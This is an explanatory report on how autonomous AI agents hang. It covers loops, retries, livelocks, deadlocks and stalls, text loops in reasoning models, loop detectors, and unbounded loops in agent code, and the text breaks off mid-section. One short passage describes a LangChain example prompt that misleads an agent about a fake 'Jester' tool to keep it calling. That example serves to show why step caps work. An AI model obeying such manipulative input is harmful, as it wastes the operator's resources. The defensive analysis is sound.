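# Hangs, loops and stalls in autonomous AI agents

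## What it means for an agent to hang

An AI agent is a language model that works in a cycle. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. An agent hangs when its run stops making progress without finishing or reporting failure. It may repeat a step, wait for a reply that never comes, wait for another agent that is waiting for it, or retry a failed action until the money runs out. Computer scientists call these liveness failures, as distinct from safety failures, in which a program does something it must never do.

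### The agent cycle

The *harness* is the program around the model. It sends the model a prompt, runs any tool the model requests (such as a shell command or a web search) and sends back the output. The request is a *tool call*, and the output is its *result*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On each pass, the model either makes a tool call or writes a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A message without a tool call ends the cycle and returns control to the user.

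One of Bolin's examples is a request to add an architecture diagram to a README file. A run on that task could go as follows, with each call on the left and its result on the right:

```
1  read README.md                → text of the file
2  write README.md with diagram  → file saved
3  read README.md                → text, now with the diagram
4  final message: diagram added  → run ends
```

The cycle has no fixed number of passes. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the cycle continues for as long as the model keeps asking for them. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software, where programmers set the control flow in advance. An agent's control flow emerges during the run from whatever the model outputs and how the harness reacts.

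The harness can also end a run itself. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as including the decision about when execution may stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions based on building one harness and testing ten others, lists the ways a run can end: a normal finish, a person pressing Stop, a step limit (about 100 in Joshi's harness), a spending cap, a final failure, a safety stop and a few more. Joshi wants the harness to record exactly one reason for every ending, since otherwise a finished run and a failed one look the same, but a run that hangs has no ending to record.

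### Safety and liveness

The vocabulary for this comes from *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), which divides the properties one has to prove about a program into two types. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. Lamport's example of safety is partial correctness, which means that if a program starts with correct input and stops, it has produced the correct output. The example of liveness is termination, which means that a program that starts with correct input will stop.

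For an agent, a correct final answer is a safety property, meaning that if the run ends, its answer must be right. An agent that never answers satisfies this property. Reaching a final answer is a liveness property, which an agent can satisfy by immediately replying "done" to every task. Users want both properties, a combination computer scientists call total correctness.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness properties exact. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into P. The violation happens at an identifiable point and can't be repaired later. P is a liveness property if every finite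 sequence of states can be continued into an execution in P. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The standard example is total correctness, which combines partial correctness (safety) with termination (liveness).

The two halves do come apart in practice. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, tested a control layer for coding agents that lets a job advance only when its patch, report and review all carry matching records. They allowed 30 minutes per task on repairs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from software repositories. Of 19 scored runs with the layer, 7 produced a correct patch, and none of the 19 reached the acknowledgement that would have closed the job. An ordinary coding agent without the layer solved 14 of 20. The study is small and exploratory, and it covers one version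 of one system, so the rates themselves do not mean much for other agents. But it does contain seven runs that were right and never finished, which a single success score would have filed as plain successes or plain failures, depending on who did the scoring. (Zhao and colleagues reserve "safety" for the layer's refusal of steps without matching evidence, and score the patch itself under "efficacy".)

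### What a deadline changes

Seeing a run finish confirms the claim "the agent eventually finishes" for that run, but no finite wait can refute it. A tester who watches a run for a week without seeing it end can't rule out that the final answer will arrive on the eighth day. This is what Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness means when the "good thing" that must eventually happen is finishing.

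"The agent finishes within 30 minutes" is a safety property if the state includes the clock. If 30 minutes pass without a final answer, the claim has been violated at an identifiable moment, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. A single timed run can therefore refute it. Such properties are often called *bounded liveness* because they require something good to happen by a deadline.

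Lamport already thought that "eventually" was too weak for real programs, which have to act within some reasonable length of time. One small program in the 1977 paper counts down from a number n and then halts. It does so for every positive n, but no single time limit covers all starting values, because n can be as large as one likes. Similarly, a coding agent facing tasks of unknown size might finish every one of them, yet some could take longer than any deadline a tester sets.

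A deadline makes the definition of a hang testable, but someone has to choose the time limit. If a run exceeds a 30-minute deadline, we know only that it needed more than 30 minutes, not how much more. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

No general checker can predict, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, and it rules out a general checker for agents too. A cap on steps, time or money still works because it ends the run without predicting anything.

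A proof of liveness, as Alpern and Schneider note, rests on a well-foundedness argument, which identifies a quantity that falls as the program runs and cannot fall forever. An agent's task rarely has such a quantity. The number of failing tests, for example, can rise as easily as it falls. The cap creates one artificially, since the number of remaining steps drops by one on each pass, and at zero the harness ends the run whatever the model outputs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches agent code for repeated paths that lack an effective bound, a problem that program analysis can address.

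The bound has to count something that keeps increasing even when the agent is stuck. A step limit cannot end a run whose current step never returns, so that case needs a timer outside the step. Joshi's list of corner cases also includes a code path that skips the step counter, so that the run never reaches its limit. A cap ends the run without completing the task, so a run that hits its cap and reports this has still failed, although it no longer hangs.

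### Five kinds of hang

The kinds of hang differ in what an observer can see in the log. New entries keep appearing during a loop, a runaway retry or a livelock, but stop during a deadlock or a stall.

In a *loop*, one agent keeps acting but repeats itself:

```
1  read config.py     → 40 lines
2  search "timeout"   → 2 matches
3  read config.py     → the same 40 lines
4  search "timeout"   → the same 2 matches
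```

The calls succeed but return nothing new, and no file changes between the first line and the last. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a working test for this. The harness counts a streak of successive calls with the same tool name and byte-identical arguments, and inserts a reminder for the model when the streak reaches five. Reading the next page of a long file changes the arguments, so it correctly ends the streak. The test would miss the trace above because its two calls alternate, and each breaks the other's streak.

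A *runaway retry* repeats a failure, and has no effective limit on how often:

```
1  upload report.pdf  → error: permission denied
2  upload report.pdf  → error: permission denied
3  upload report.pdf  → error: permission denied
4  upload report.pdf  → error: permission denied
```

Unlimited retrying differs from a loop in that the result column shows an error. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* makes the same distinction, with one reminder for repeated calls that merely return an existing result and another for calls that keep failing in the same way. The missing limit matters as much as the error, because three attempts followed by an honest report of failure would be ordinary error handling. The repetition can also come from the code that sends requests to a service, which may resend them automatically. The model's history then contains a single call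 while the service receives hundreds.

A *livelock* needs at least two agents, which keep reacting to each other while none of them advances:

```
1  agent A renames the field to user_id  → B's tests fail
2  agent B renames the field to userId   → A's tests fail
3  agent A renames the field to user_id  → B's tests fail
4  agent B renames the field to userId   → A's tests fail
```

Each agent makes a sensible repair after a real change in its surroundings, so the loop is visible only when the two logs are read side by side. The sign of a livelock is that either agent would finish if the other stopped. Conversation can produce the same pattern. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) describe a conversation loop between two agents as one of the case studies from two weeks of experiments with autonomous agents in a live laboratory.

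In a *deadlock*, each of several agents waits for something another one holds:

```
1  agent A locks schema.sql
2  agent B locks api.py
3  agent A waits for api.py
4  agent B waits for schema.sql
```

Nothing happens after the fourth line. To identify a deadlock, one asks what each silent agent is waiting for and who holds it, and finds that the answers form a circle. Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock as a safety property, although hangs are generally liveness failures. This fits their definition because a deadlock begins at an identifiable moment, here the fourth line, and no continuation can undo it if neither agent ever lets go. A deadlock can therefore be detected when it occurs. A loop can't be identified with the same certainty, because a language model's output varies even on identical input, and the fifth pass may go differently from the first four. The exact conditions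 for a deadlock are part of the wider problem of agents that wait for each other.

A *stall* is a wait for a tool, a service or a person that does not answer:

```
10:00  request sent to the payment service
10:01  no reply
10:30  no reply
11:00  no reply
```

The waiting agent cannot distinguish this from a deadlock, but the payment service is not waiting for anything the agent has. Lamport's proofs of liveness exclude this case because they assume that every process that has not halted keeps moving. No one can assume that of the model providers, websites and people that agents depend on. Ordinary health checks do not help much either. A server platform's "liveness probe" establishes only that a process is running, and Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* that an agent can pass such a check while its task waits on somebody else. Their proposed standard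 has separate states for an agent that no longer sends signals and for one that sends them without making progress.

Papers use these terms differently, so their counts have to be matched to the definitions used here. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "livelock" for a single agent's repeated tool calls, which this report calls a loop. Chen and colleagues sorted 255 bug reports from four agent projects by symptom and found 33 cases of "retry loop" and 9 of "hang". Their "hang" covers only agents that stop responding or sit waiting, so hangs under the broader definition fall into both groups. On that reading, most of the agents that hung were still active.

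### Borderline cases

A run that a tester kills at 30 minutes might have delivered a correct answer at 40. Such a run did not hang, because it was still making progress, but it did break the 30-minute requirement. At minute 30, the tester usually cannot tell whether a run is slow or hung. Joshi observes that nothing on the screen distinguishes a dead provider from a model still working on its answer, and Gosmar and colleagues make the same complaint about hung and slow agents. The definition of a hang specifies what needs to be detected but not how to detect it.

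Some agents should never finish. An agent that watches a server for intrusions has failed if it terminates, so termination is the wrong liveness property to require of it. Lamport's first liveness proof concerns two programs that also run forever, one putting messages into a buffer and the other taking them out, and it shows that the number of messages handled grows without end. Alpern and Schneider describe two properties that suit such agents. Starvation freedom means that a process makes progress infinitely often, and guaranteed service means that every request eventually gets a response. A monitor hangs when alerts arrive and it stops handling them, even if its process still looks active. Testing for this again requires a time limit, such as five minutes per alert.

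An agent that polls a long build is harder to classify. Once a minute it asks for the build's status, and forty times in a row it gets back "running". The calls and results are byte-identical, so the streak counter described above would flag the fifth. But the build and the task are advancing, so this is not a hang under the definition; the progress takes place outside the agent. If the build process died in the tenth minute and the status page still reads "running", the same log records a stall. The agent's calls can't distinguish the two cases, which takes evidence from the build itself, such as a growing output file. Joshi describes a design that avoids polling, in which the harness moves a long command to the background and notifies the model when it ends. This helps only if the harness reports accurately. In Joshi's harness, a command with a three-second timeout was reported as timed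 out but kept running and held the turn open for 45 seconds.

Waiting for a person raises a similar difficulty. Gosmar and colleagues count waiting for human approval as a legitimate state, which it plainly is for the first hour, but by the third day most people would call it a stall. The definition sets no cutoff between the two, and I doubt a general one exists, because it depends on how soon a reply was due.

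An agent can also stop too early. Chen and colleagues describe a Codex agent that had edited several files of a Java project when the harness compressed its history into a short summary that omitted the edits. The agent then behaved as if it had just started, wrote a new plan and waited for the user, with no warning that anything had gone wrong. They class this as a silent error, the most common symptom in their collection, with 108 of the 255 reports. In Lamport's terms it is a safety failure, because the agent stopped without the correct output. It is not a hang as long as someone is there to read the plan and take over. In an unattended run, the agent stalls if the harness keeps the run open for a reply. If the harness treats the message as final, it records an early finish.

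## Agents that repeat themselves without progress

A language model can repeat the same sentence within one response, and an agent can repeat the same tool call across many steps. The harness logs each repeated call separately, but a looping response looks like a slow one from outside, and the step counter doesn't advance until the response ends. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, notes that a single looping response can stall an agent's entire run.

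### Repeated text inside one response

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured text loops in nine open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They gave the models problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and allowed up to 30,000 tokens (word pieces) per response. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

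All nine models looped at temperature 0. The table gives the rates for six of them, under this test and under a looser one:

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

The looser test adds little useful information. Pipis and colleagues read the responses that only it had flagged and found that almost all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

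Under the strict test, smaller models loop more than larger ones of the same family. Both OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning that they are "students" trained on text written by a larger "teacher". QwQ-32B hardly loops. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly could not loop seven times as often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops to errors in learning. Models also loop more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception, because they often found the answer and then kept writing that they were about to give it, which happens more often on problems they can solve.

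Raising the temperature removes most of the looping, but the student models still write much longer responses than their teacher model. Some of the extra length may be reworded repetition. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) checked failed AIME 2025 solutions for places where the model returned to a step it had already rejected. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did this in 83% of its failures when it always took the most probable token, and still in 48% when it sampled.

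### How a text loop starts and keeps going

In the proposed explanation, a model reaches a point in a proof where it can either take the next step or restate something already known. Suppose the training text takes the next step with probability 1 − p and restates with probability p. Restating is easy to learn, but the right next step differs from problem to problem, and the model can't distinguish it from n − 1 other plausible steps. Pipis and colleagues prove that the best the model can do in training is to give each of the n candidates a probability of (1 − p)/n, while restating keeps its full probability p.

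With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the model assigns a probability of 0.14 to the right step and 0.30 to restating. At temperature 0 it therefore restates every time, although its training text moved forward 70% of the time.

To test this, the researchers trained a small model on walks through a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At temperature 0, the model shuttled between the start and the fork and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. In another version, all five branches were equally good guesses, so nothing was hard to learn. The model still gave them slightly different probabilities, and the most probable branch stayed the same on 80% of successive visits to the fork. At temperature 0, it kept going down the same wrong branch and solved 44% of the graphs, compared with about 99% with some randomness.

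Once a loop begins, each repetition makes the next more likely. In the graph experiments, the probability of repeating approached 1 as a loop continued, even when only one in a thousand training examples contained a loop.

There is less evidence that real models loop for these reasons. Pipis and colleagues cut one OpenThinker3 response just before its final loop and had the student and teacher models each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, as the judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. The result fits the explanation well, but it comes from a single problem.

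### Text loops in newer measurements

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relation between looping and either model size or distillation. The study used 700 tasks chosen because they provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and counted repeated digits separately from repeated statements. Across three Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the overall rate stays near 30%, apparently because statement loops fall with size, from 10.4% to 5.4% and 4.3%, while digit loops rise from 18.9% to 22.0% and 26.4%. The loops that Pipis and colleagues describe in detail consist of repeated statements, so the two studies may disagree less than their summaries suggest.

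Closed models looped less often on the same tasks. With reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped in 5.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 4.7%, and neither looped on AIME 2025. Both models date from 2025, and a benchmark built to cause loops is weak evidence of how often loops occur in ordinary use.

*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response. On several pairings of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses hit the limit while the model was still reasoning, so it never wrote any code. Of the responses that ended this way, 94% contained a loop. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models hit the limit less often.

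One loop detector takes the last 64 characters of the text, finds the nearest earlier place where they occur, and treats the distance between the two as the length of one cycle. It then follows the repetition backwards until the pattern breaks, and reports a loop if the repeated stretch covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. An exact test like this misses a numbered list in which every line has the same content but a new number. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes such a case and adds a separate check for phrases that recur inside changing lines.

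Developers have begun training models not to loop. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a method that finds the token at which a loop begins and teaches the model to prefer a different token at that point. The method reduced looping from 10.2% to 1.4% of responses to hard mathematics and coding prompts in an early version of one of the company's small models. *Jais 3* reports applying the same method to all six of its models, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

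### The same action across steps

An agent can also vary its text and still do the same thing at every step. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a step in which the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. One agent in the paper had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it didn't mark that server as visited until later in the run.

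A run counts as looping in this study if it contains even one such step. This is a low threshold, and many of these runs did not hang. Still, looping runs by Qwen3-8B contained 6.5 looping actions on average.

Agents loop partly because they lose the record of what they have already done. On CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into sequences of tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when its whole history was available. The rate rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised everything beyond 4,096 tokens. The researchers then took 300 points at which the agent was about to act, and either kept or deleted the record of its latest call. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time when the record was kept and 48.8% of the time when it was deleted.

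Agents still looped in 62.7% of runs when their summaries included a ledger of past actions. In a quarter of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that was still verbatim in its context. The Gemini models tested with and without compression, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, also looped more with it. However, the harness summarised their histories at only 1,400 tokens, and working agents usually keep far longer histories, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the rates.

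Averaged over six Qwen3 and Gemini models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, against 33.4% of other runs. But a hard task can cause both the loop and the failure. In further tests by Chen, Singh and colleagues, a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result left Qwen3-8B's success rate unchanged at about 25%. Training the model to prefer the action that had later got it out of a loop cut its steps per task from 15.0 to 4.7, again with hardly any change in success. The same training raised success by about 7 percentage points for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Loops therefore mostly wasted steps for the smallest model, but probably also prevented some correct answers for the larger ones.

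An older, much-cited figure of 15.7% for step repetition most likely comes from MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), MAST is based on more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks and distinguishes 14 kinds of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes the 15.7% to its own runs, but it also gives 32.3% for poor coordination between agents, which is exactly the figure that *Token Coherence* (2026) cites from MAST. The 15.7% describes agents from 2025 and earlier, and it measures how common step repetition is as a type of failure, not what share of all steps are repeats.

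*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also reports that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, the reverse of the pattern on CodeGym. The tasks differ, and so do the tests for repetition, since the MAST label does not require an identical result. Some repetition seems to be a normal part of exploring.

### Do action loops build up gradually?

In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues examined whether agents that type commands into a terminal start looping suddenly or show warning signs first. Klear-8B-SFT looped in 26.7% of cases and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B in 13.7%.

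One method for detecting loops measures the entropy of the agent's actions, which it derives from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Entropy is high when many continuations are about equally likely and near zero when one is almost certain. For example, a choice between two equally likely commands has an entropy of 1 bit, while a choice at 99 to 1 has 0.08 bits. At each turn, the method uses a Mann–Whitney U test to compare the entropies in a recent window with those from runs that did not loop. The test ranks the two sets of values together and checks whether one set tends to be lower.

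Entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the first repetition, so these loops built up gradually. Within a single response, however, Duan, Pang and colleagues saw entropy drop abruptly when the loop began. They also found that the model restated the same ideas in different words before it repeated itself word for word. Both studies therefore suggest that loops could be detected before literal repetition starts, and earlier in agents than in single responses.

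An alarm based on low entropy can go off when nothing is wrong, because a competent agent is also sure of its next command when the task is easy. This is why the comparison with normal runs matters. The alarm can also miss failures. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues found that agents in training can fall back on fixed templates while their entropy stays stable, because the templates look varied.

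Acting on the warning helped a little. Raising the temperature when a loop seemed likely cut the rates to 22.9% and 8.2%, and summarising the history cut them to 24.5% and 9.6%. On CodeGym, however, summaries made loops more common. The results probably differ because a routine summary removes the record of what the agent has done, while one written as a loop develops also removes the repetitive text that drives the loop.

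Duan, Shieh and colleagues call recovery from a loop rare, and say that the agent usually continues until it reaches its time or output limit. On CodeGym, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the task in just over half of its looping runs. Much of this difference comes from how a loop is defined, since agents recover from a single repeated call far more easily than from an entrenched cycle. The harness can also break a loop. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for genetic data analysis, it prompts the model to stop and summarise when the model keeps repeating a call, and this ended 12 of 14 loops.

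### A loop detector, step by step

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes the basic design. At each step the harness computes a hash of the tool's name and its arguments. A hash is a short fingerprint that is always the same for identical input and practically never the same for different input. The harness then compares it with the hashes of the last W steps and raises a flag if it finds a match:

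flag step t if h(t) = h(i) for some earlier step i with t − W ≤ i < t

Here is the detector with W = 3, running on the alternating loop that defeated the streak counter described earlier:

```
step  call               hash  earlier hashes  verdict
1     read config.py     a1    none            pass
2     search "timeout"   b7    a1              pass
3     read config.py     a1    a1 b7           FLAG
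4     search "timeout"   b7    a1 b7 a1        FLAG
```

It catches the cycle at the third step. In general, it catches any cycle of up to W calls, so at this setting it would miss a cycle of four. A larger W catches longer cycles but also flags more legitimate work, such as running the same test suite after every edit.

Now the agent rewords its search each time, and each search returns the same three pages:

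```
step  call                                 hash  verdict
1     search "agent default timeout"       c3    pass
2     search "default timeout for agents"  d9    pass
3     search "what timeout do agents use"  e2    pass
```

The hashes differ, so the detector misses the loop entirely. On an agent that is polling a build, it makes the opposite mistake:

```
step  call              result   hash  verdict
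1     get build status  running  f5    pass
2     get build status  running  f5    FLAG
3     get build status  running  f5    FLAG
4     get build status  passed   f5    FLAG
```

A harness that ends the run at the first flag would stop this agent two steps before the good news.

One fix is to hash the result along with the call. The detector then no longer flags step 4 or a repeated test run whose output has changed. In the CodeGym runs, 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new, and the share rose to 69.8% after training against loops. If a detector compares only the calls, a larger share of its flags are therefore false alarms after training, because the agent makes fewer pointless repeats.

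Another fix is to compare the results of calls instead of the calls themselves. Docs.rs' *Module loop_detect*, the documentation of a small programming library, lists repeated results as one of three signals, alongside identical calls and calls that differ only in flags or quotation marks. Comparing results would catch the reworded search, but it would also flag an agent that saves several different files in a row and gets "file saved" each time.

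| The detector compares | Alternating calls | Reworded search | Polling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | caught at step 3 | missed | wrongly flags steps 2 to 4 |
| Calls with results | caught at step 3 | missed | wrongly flags steps 2 and 3 |
| Results only | caught at step 3 | caught at step 2 | wrongly flags steps 2 and 3 |

None of the three handles polling correctly, because a working build and a stalled one can produce the same log. A harness can exempt status calls and give them a separate time limit.

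Designers can also require more evidence before intervening. One rule in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, requires four identical pairs of call and result in a row, so shorter repeats don't trigger it. An alternating cycle never produces four identical pairs in a row, so detecting it requires a separate check. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) describes a method that first looks for a recurring pattern of calls and then checks whether the content is similar in meaning. This distinguishes a loop from repeated use of a tool for different purposes. The method could also catch the reworded search, though someone has to set the similarity threshold.

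### Comparing states instead of actions

Whether a repeated action makes sense depends on what has changed since the last time. Opening a cupboard again is reasonable if somebody has put something in it. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the same action recurring in the same state. A fast model called Jev controls their agent, picking from a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning.

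In one simulated household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in uncooled, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. The loop detector describes the agent's state using fields such as its location, what it carries and the confirmed condition of objects. It leaves out the history and step number because they change at every step, so no state would recur if they were included. When Jev proposed to examine the closed microwave for the third time in the same state, the harness blocked the action and let a larger language model take two steps. The larger model opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev then finished the task at step 34, whereas without this help it repeated itself until the 100-step limit.

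The experiment also shows that detecting a loop is different from knowing what to do next. On MapReader, a navigation task, Jev alone succeeded in 39% of cases. Making it take its next-best action whenever the detector fired raised the success rate to 62%, and calling in a larger model raised it to 99% on average.

State comparison works well in a text game because the game has few relevant facts and displays them reliably. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging code that runs on graphics processors, uses a similar comparison. It flags a run if the code returns exactly to an earlier version or if the same error survives three rounds of repair. The first check compares hashes of the code, and the documentation gives it a false-positive rate of zero because two different programs will practically never share a hash. A match means that the code is the same, but the agent may not be stuck.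 It may have undone a failed experiment and learned from it, as a programmer might.

### Why progress is hard to define

In the graph experiments of Pipis and colleagues, a step makes progress if it brings the walk closer to the goal. They point out that progress in real reasoning has no such exact definition, since it is hard even to say which pieces of text count as the same action. In one of their examples, a model counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 derived a correct condition on the digits, but then made a mistake and reached a contradiction. It started again several times, each time deriving the same condition and making the same mistake. Most of the individual steps were sound and moved the argument forward, but the solution as a whole made no progress.

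Lack of progress is harder to detect in open-ended tasks. An agent writing a market analysis may rule out ten possibilities through ten searches that find nothing, all without changing its draft. It may also rewrite the introduction ten times without improving it. A detector that only checks whether the file has changed would stop the agent during the searches but let the rewrites continue. The amount of work an agent does is no guide to its progress either. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that models' reasoning becomes more repetitive as it gets longer.

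The remaining option is to have a model judge progress. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, does this in two stages. A lightweight rule first checks for repeated or cyclic actions. If it finds any, a language model receives the task, the current screenshot and the recent steps, and judges whether the agent is really stuck. This can avoid mistakenly treating an agent as stuck when it is clicking through a long list. But the judge is the same local model that chose the actions, so if it has misread the screen, it may well misread it again. The system also misses loops whose actions look different each time, because the model is consulted only after the rule detects repetition.

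## Loops that the program never limits

A loop detector can misclassify a running agent. A hard limit on steps, time or money doesn't depend on detecting a loop, but it helps only if it applies to the part of the program that repeats. Developers can often check this before running the agent by looking for the repeated path and its limit in the code. Hou and colleagues automated the check in a tool called IAL-Scan and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. They call a repeated path without such a limit an *infinite agentic loop*.

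### What makes a loop infinite

Code contains an infinite agentic loop if it meets three conditions:

- It has a feedback path, meaning that the output of a model, tool or agent can send execution back to an earlier step.
- Each pass along the path can do something costly, such as calling a model, or can add to stored data, such as the message history.
- No effective bound covers the path.

Ordinary agents also have a feedback path, and each pass along it uses resources. The loop is a defect only when the program doesn't limit it. The definition concerns what the program allows, so code can have the defect even if every run so far has ended properly.

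An agent normally stops when the model answers without requesting a tool. This doesn't limit the number of steps, because the model can always request another tool, and whoever writes its input can influence that choice. LangChain's *Max Iterations*, an older guide to an agent framework (a library of ready-made harness parts), demonstrates this with a prompt about a nonexistent tool called Jester. The prompt tells the agent that Jester only works on the third call, and that anyone who says the tool is invalid is lying. A cap of two steps ends the run after two failed calls, regardless of the prompt.

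*λ_A* (2026) has more lenient rules for checking whether agents' configuration files include a way to stop. Under these rules, matching a phrase in the model's own output counts as a way to stop. In AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, a conversation can end when a message contains an agreed stop word. The paper's rule for group chats flags a chat only if it has neither a stop word nor a limit on turns or rounds. A stop word alone does not meet Hou and colleagues' standard, because the agents may never write it.

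### One loop, line by line

One example comes from bisheng, an open-source platform for building applications on language models. The function sends requests to models from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
1   finish_reason = None
2   while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
3       result = call_model(messages)
4       finish_reason = result.finish_reason
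5       for call in result.tool_calls:
6           if call.name == "$web_search":
7               messages.append(result.message)
8               messages.append(call.arguments)
9           else:
10              break
11  return result
```

Line 2 starts a loop that repeats for as long as the model returns tool calls. Line 3, the costly step, calls the model with the whole message history. Line 4 reads why the response ended, which is "tool_calls" if the model called a tool. For each web search, lines 7 and 8 add the model's tool call and a tool message to the history. Execution then returns to line 2, and the next model call sends the longer history. The `break` in line 10 exits only the inner loop that starts in line 5.

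The loop also repeats if the model calls a tool other than web search. Line 10 skips the call and adds nothing to the history, but the finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the program sends the same request again. A response with no finish reason keeps the loop going too, even if it contains a complete answer.

When the history does grow, the cost rises faster than the number of passes. Suppose the first request has 2,000 tokens and each pass adds 500. Then n passes send a total of 2,000n + 250n(n − 1) tokens. Ten passes send 42,500 tokens, while a hundred send about 2.7 million, or 63 times as many. Eventually the history would exceed the model's limit and the provider would probably reject the request, but by then the operator would have paid for all the earlier ones. A loop that repeats an unchanged request would never reach that limit.

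A counter that ends the outer loop after, say, ten passes would remove the defect. The function would then also have to report failure, because its last result would be a tool request rather than an answer.

### Caps that miss the loop

Many programs have a cap in the wrong place. In this sketch, one agent writes a draft and another evaluates it:

```
1  feedback, approved = task, False
2  while not approved:
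3      draft = run(writer, feedback, max_turns=10)
4      approved, feedback = run(evaluator, draft, max_turns=10)
```

Each call to an agent ends after at most ten turns, but the next call starts a new count, and nothing limits the number of calls. Suppose the writer needs three turns, the evaluator needs two, and the evaluator always finds something to improve. The program then loops forever at five turns per pass, and neither agent reaches its cap. Hou and colleagues therefore accept a turn cap on an inner agent as a bound on the outer cycle only if it also controls that cycle. If line 2 allowed at most five passes, the program could use no more than 5 × (10 + 10) = 100 turns.

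The cap in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework for building agents, works like the one in the sketch. According to OpenAI's *Runner* documentation, a turn is one model call plus any tool calls it leads to, and the limit applies to a single call of the run function. Exceeding the limit raises an error, which would also end the outer loop unless the developer catches the error and tries again.

A cap can also miss a loop if it doesn't count the loop's iterations. In LangGraph, developers describe an agent as a graph whose nodes do the work and whose edges determine what runs next. According to LangChain's *Graph API* documentation, the cap counts *super-steps*. Nodes that run in parallel share one super-step, and nodes that run in sequence use one each. Repeating a loop inside a single node therefore doesn't add to the count.

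One of the confirmed failures, in an NVIDIA sample application, appears to have this form. The application's virtual assistant calls a model inside a loop with no end condition of its own. If the response contains neither text nor a tool call, the code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. The function containing the loop takes a state and a configuration and returns an update to the state, as LangGraph nodes do. If it runs as a LangGraph node, the loop will never trigger LangGraph's cap, even if the model keeps returning empty responses.

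A limit on turns may not limit tool calls. TanStack's *maxIterations* documentation warns that one model turn can produce many parallel tool calls and recommends a separate budget for them.

### How IAL-Scan works

Searching the code for `while` statements would miss many of these loops. A LangGraph developer can add one edge from the model to the tools and another from the tools back to the model, and the program will loop without a loop statement. The search would also find thousands of harmless loops, such as those that read a file line by line.

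IAL-Scan starts by parsing a project's Python files and extracting the facts that matter for repetition. For the bisheng function, these are roughly:

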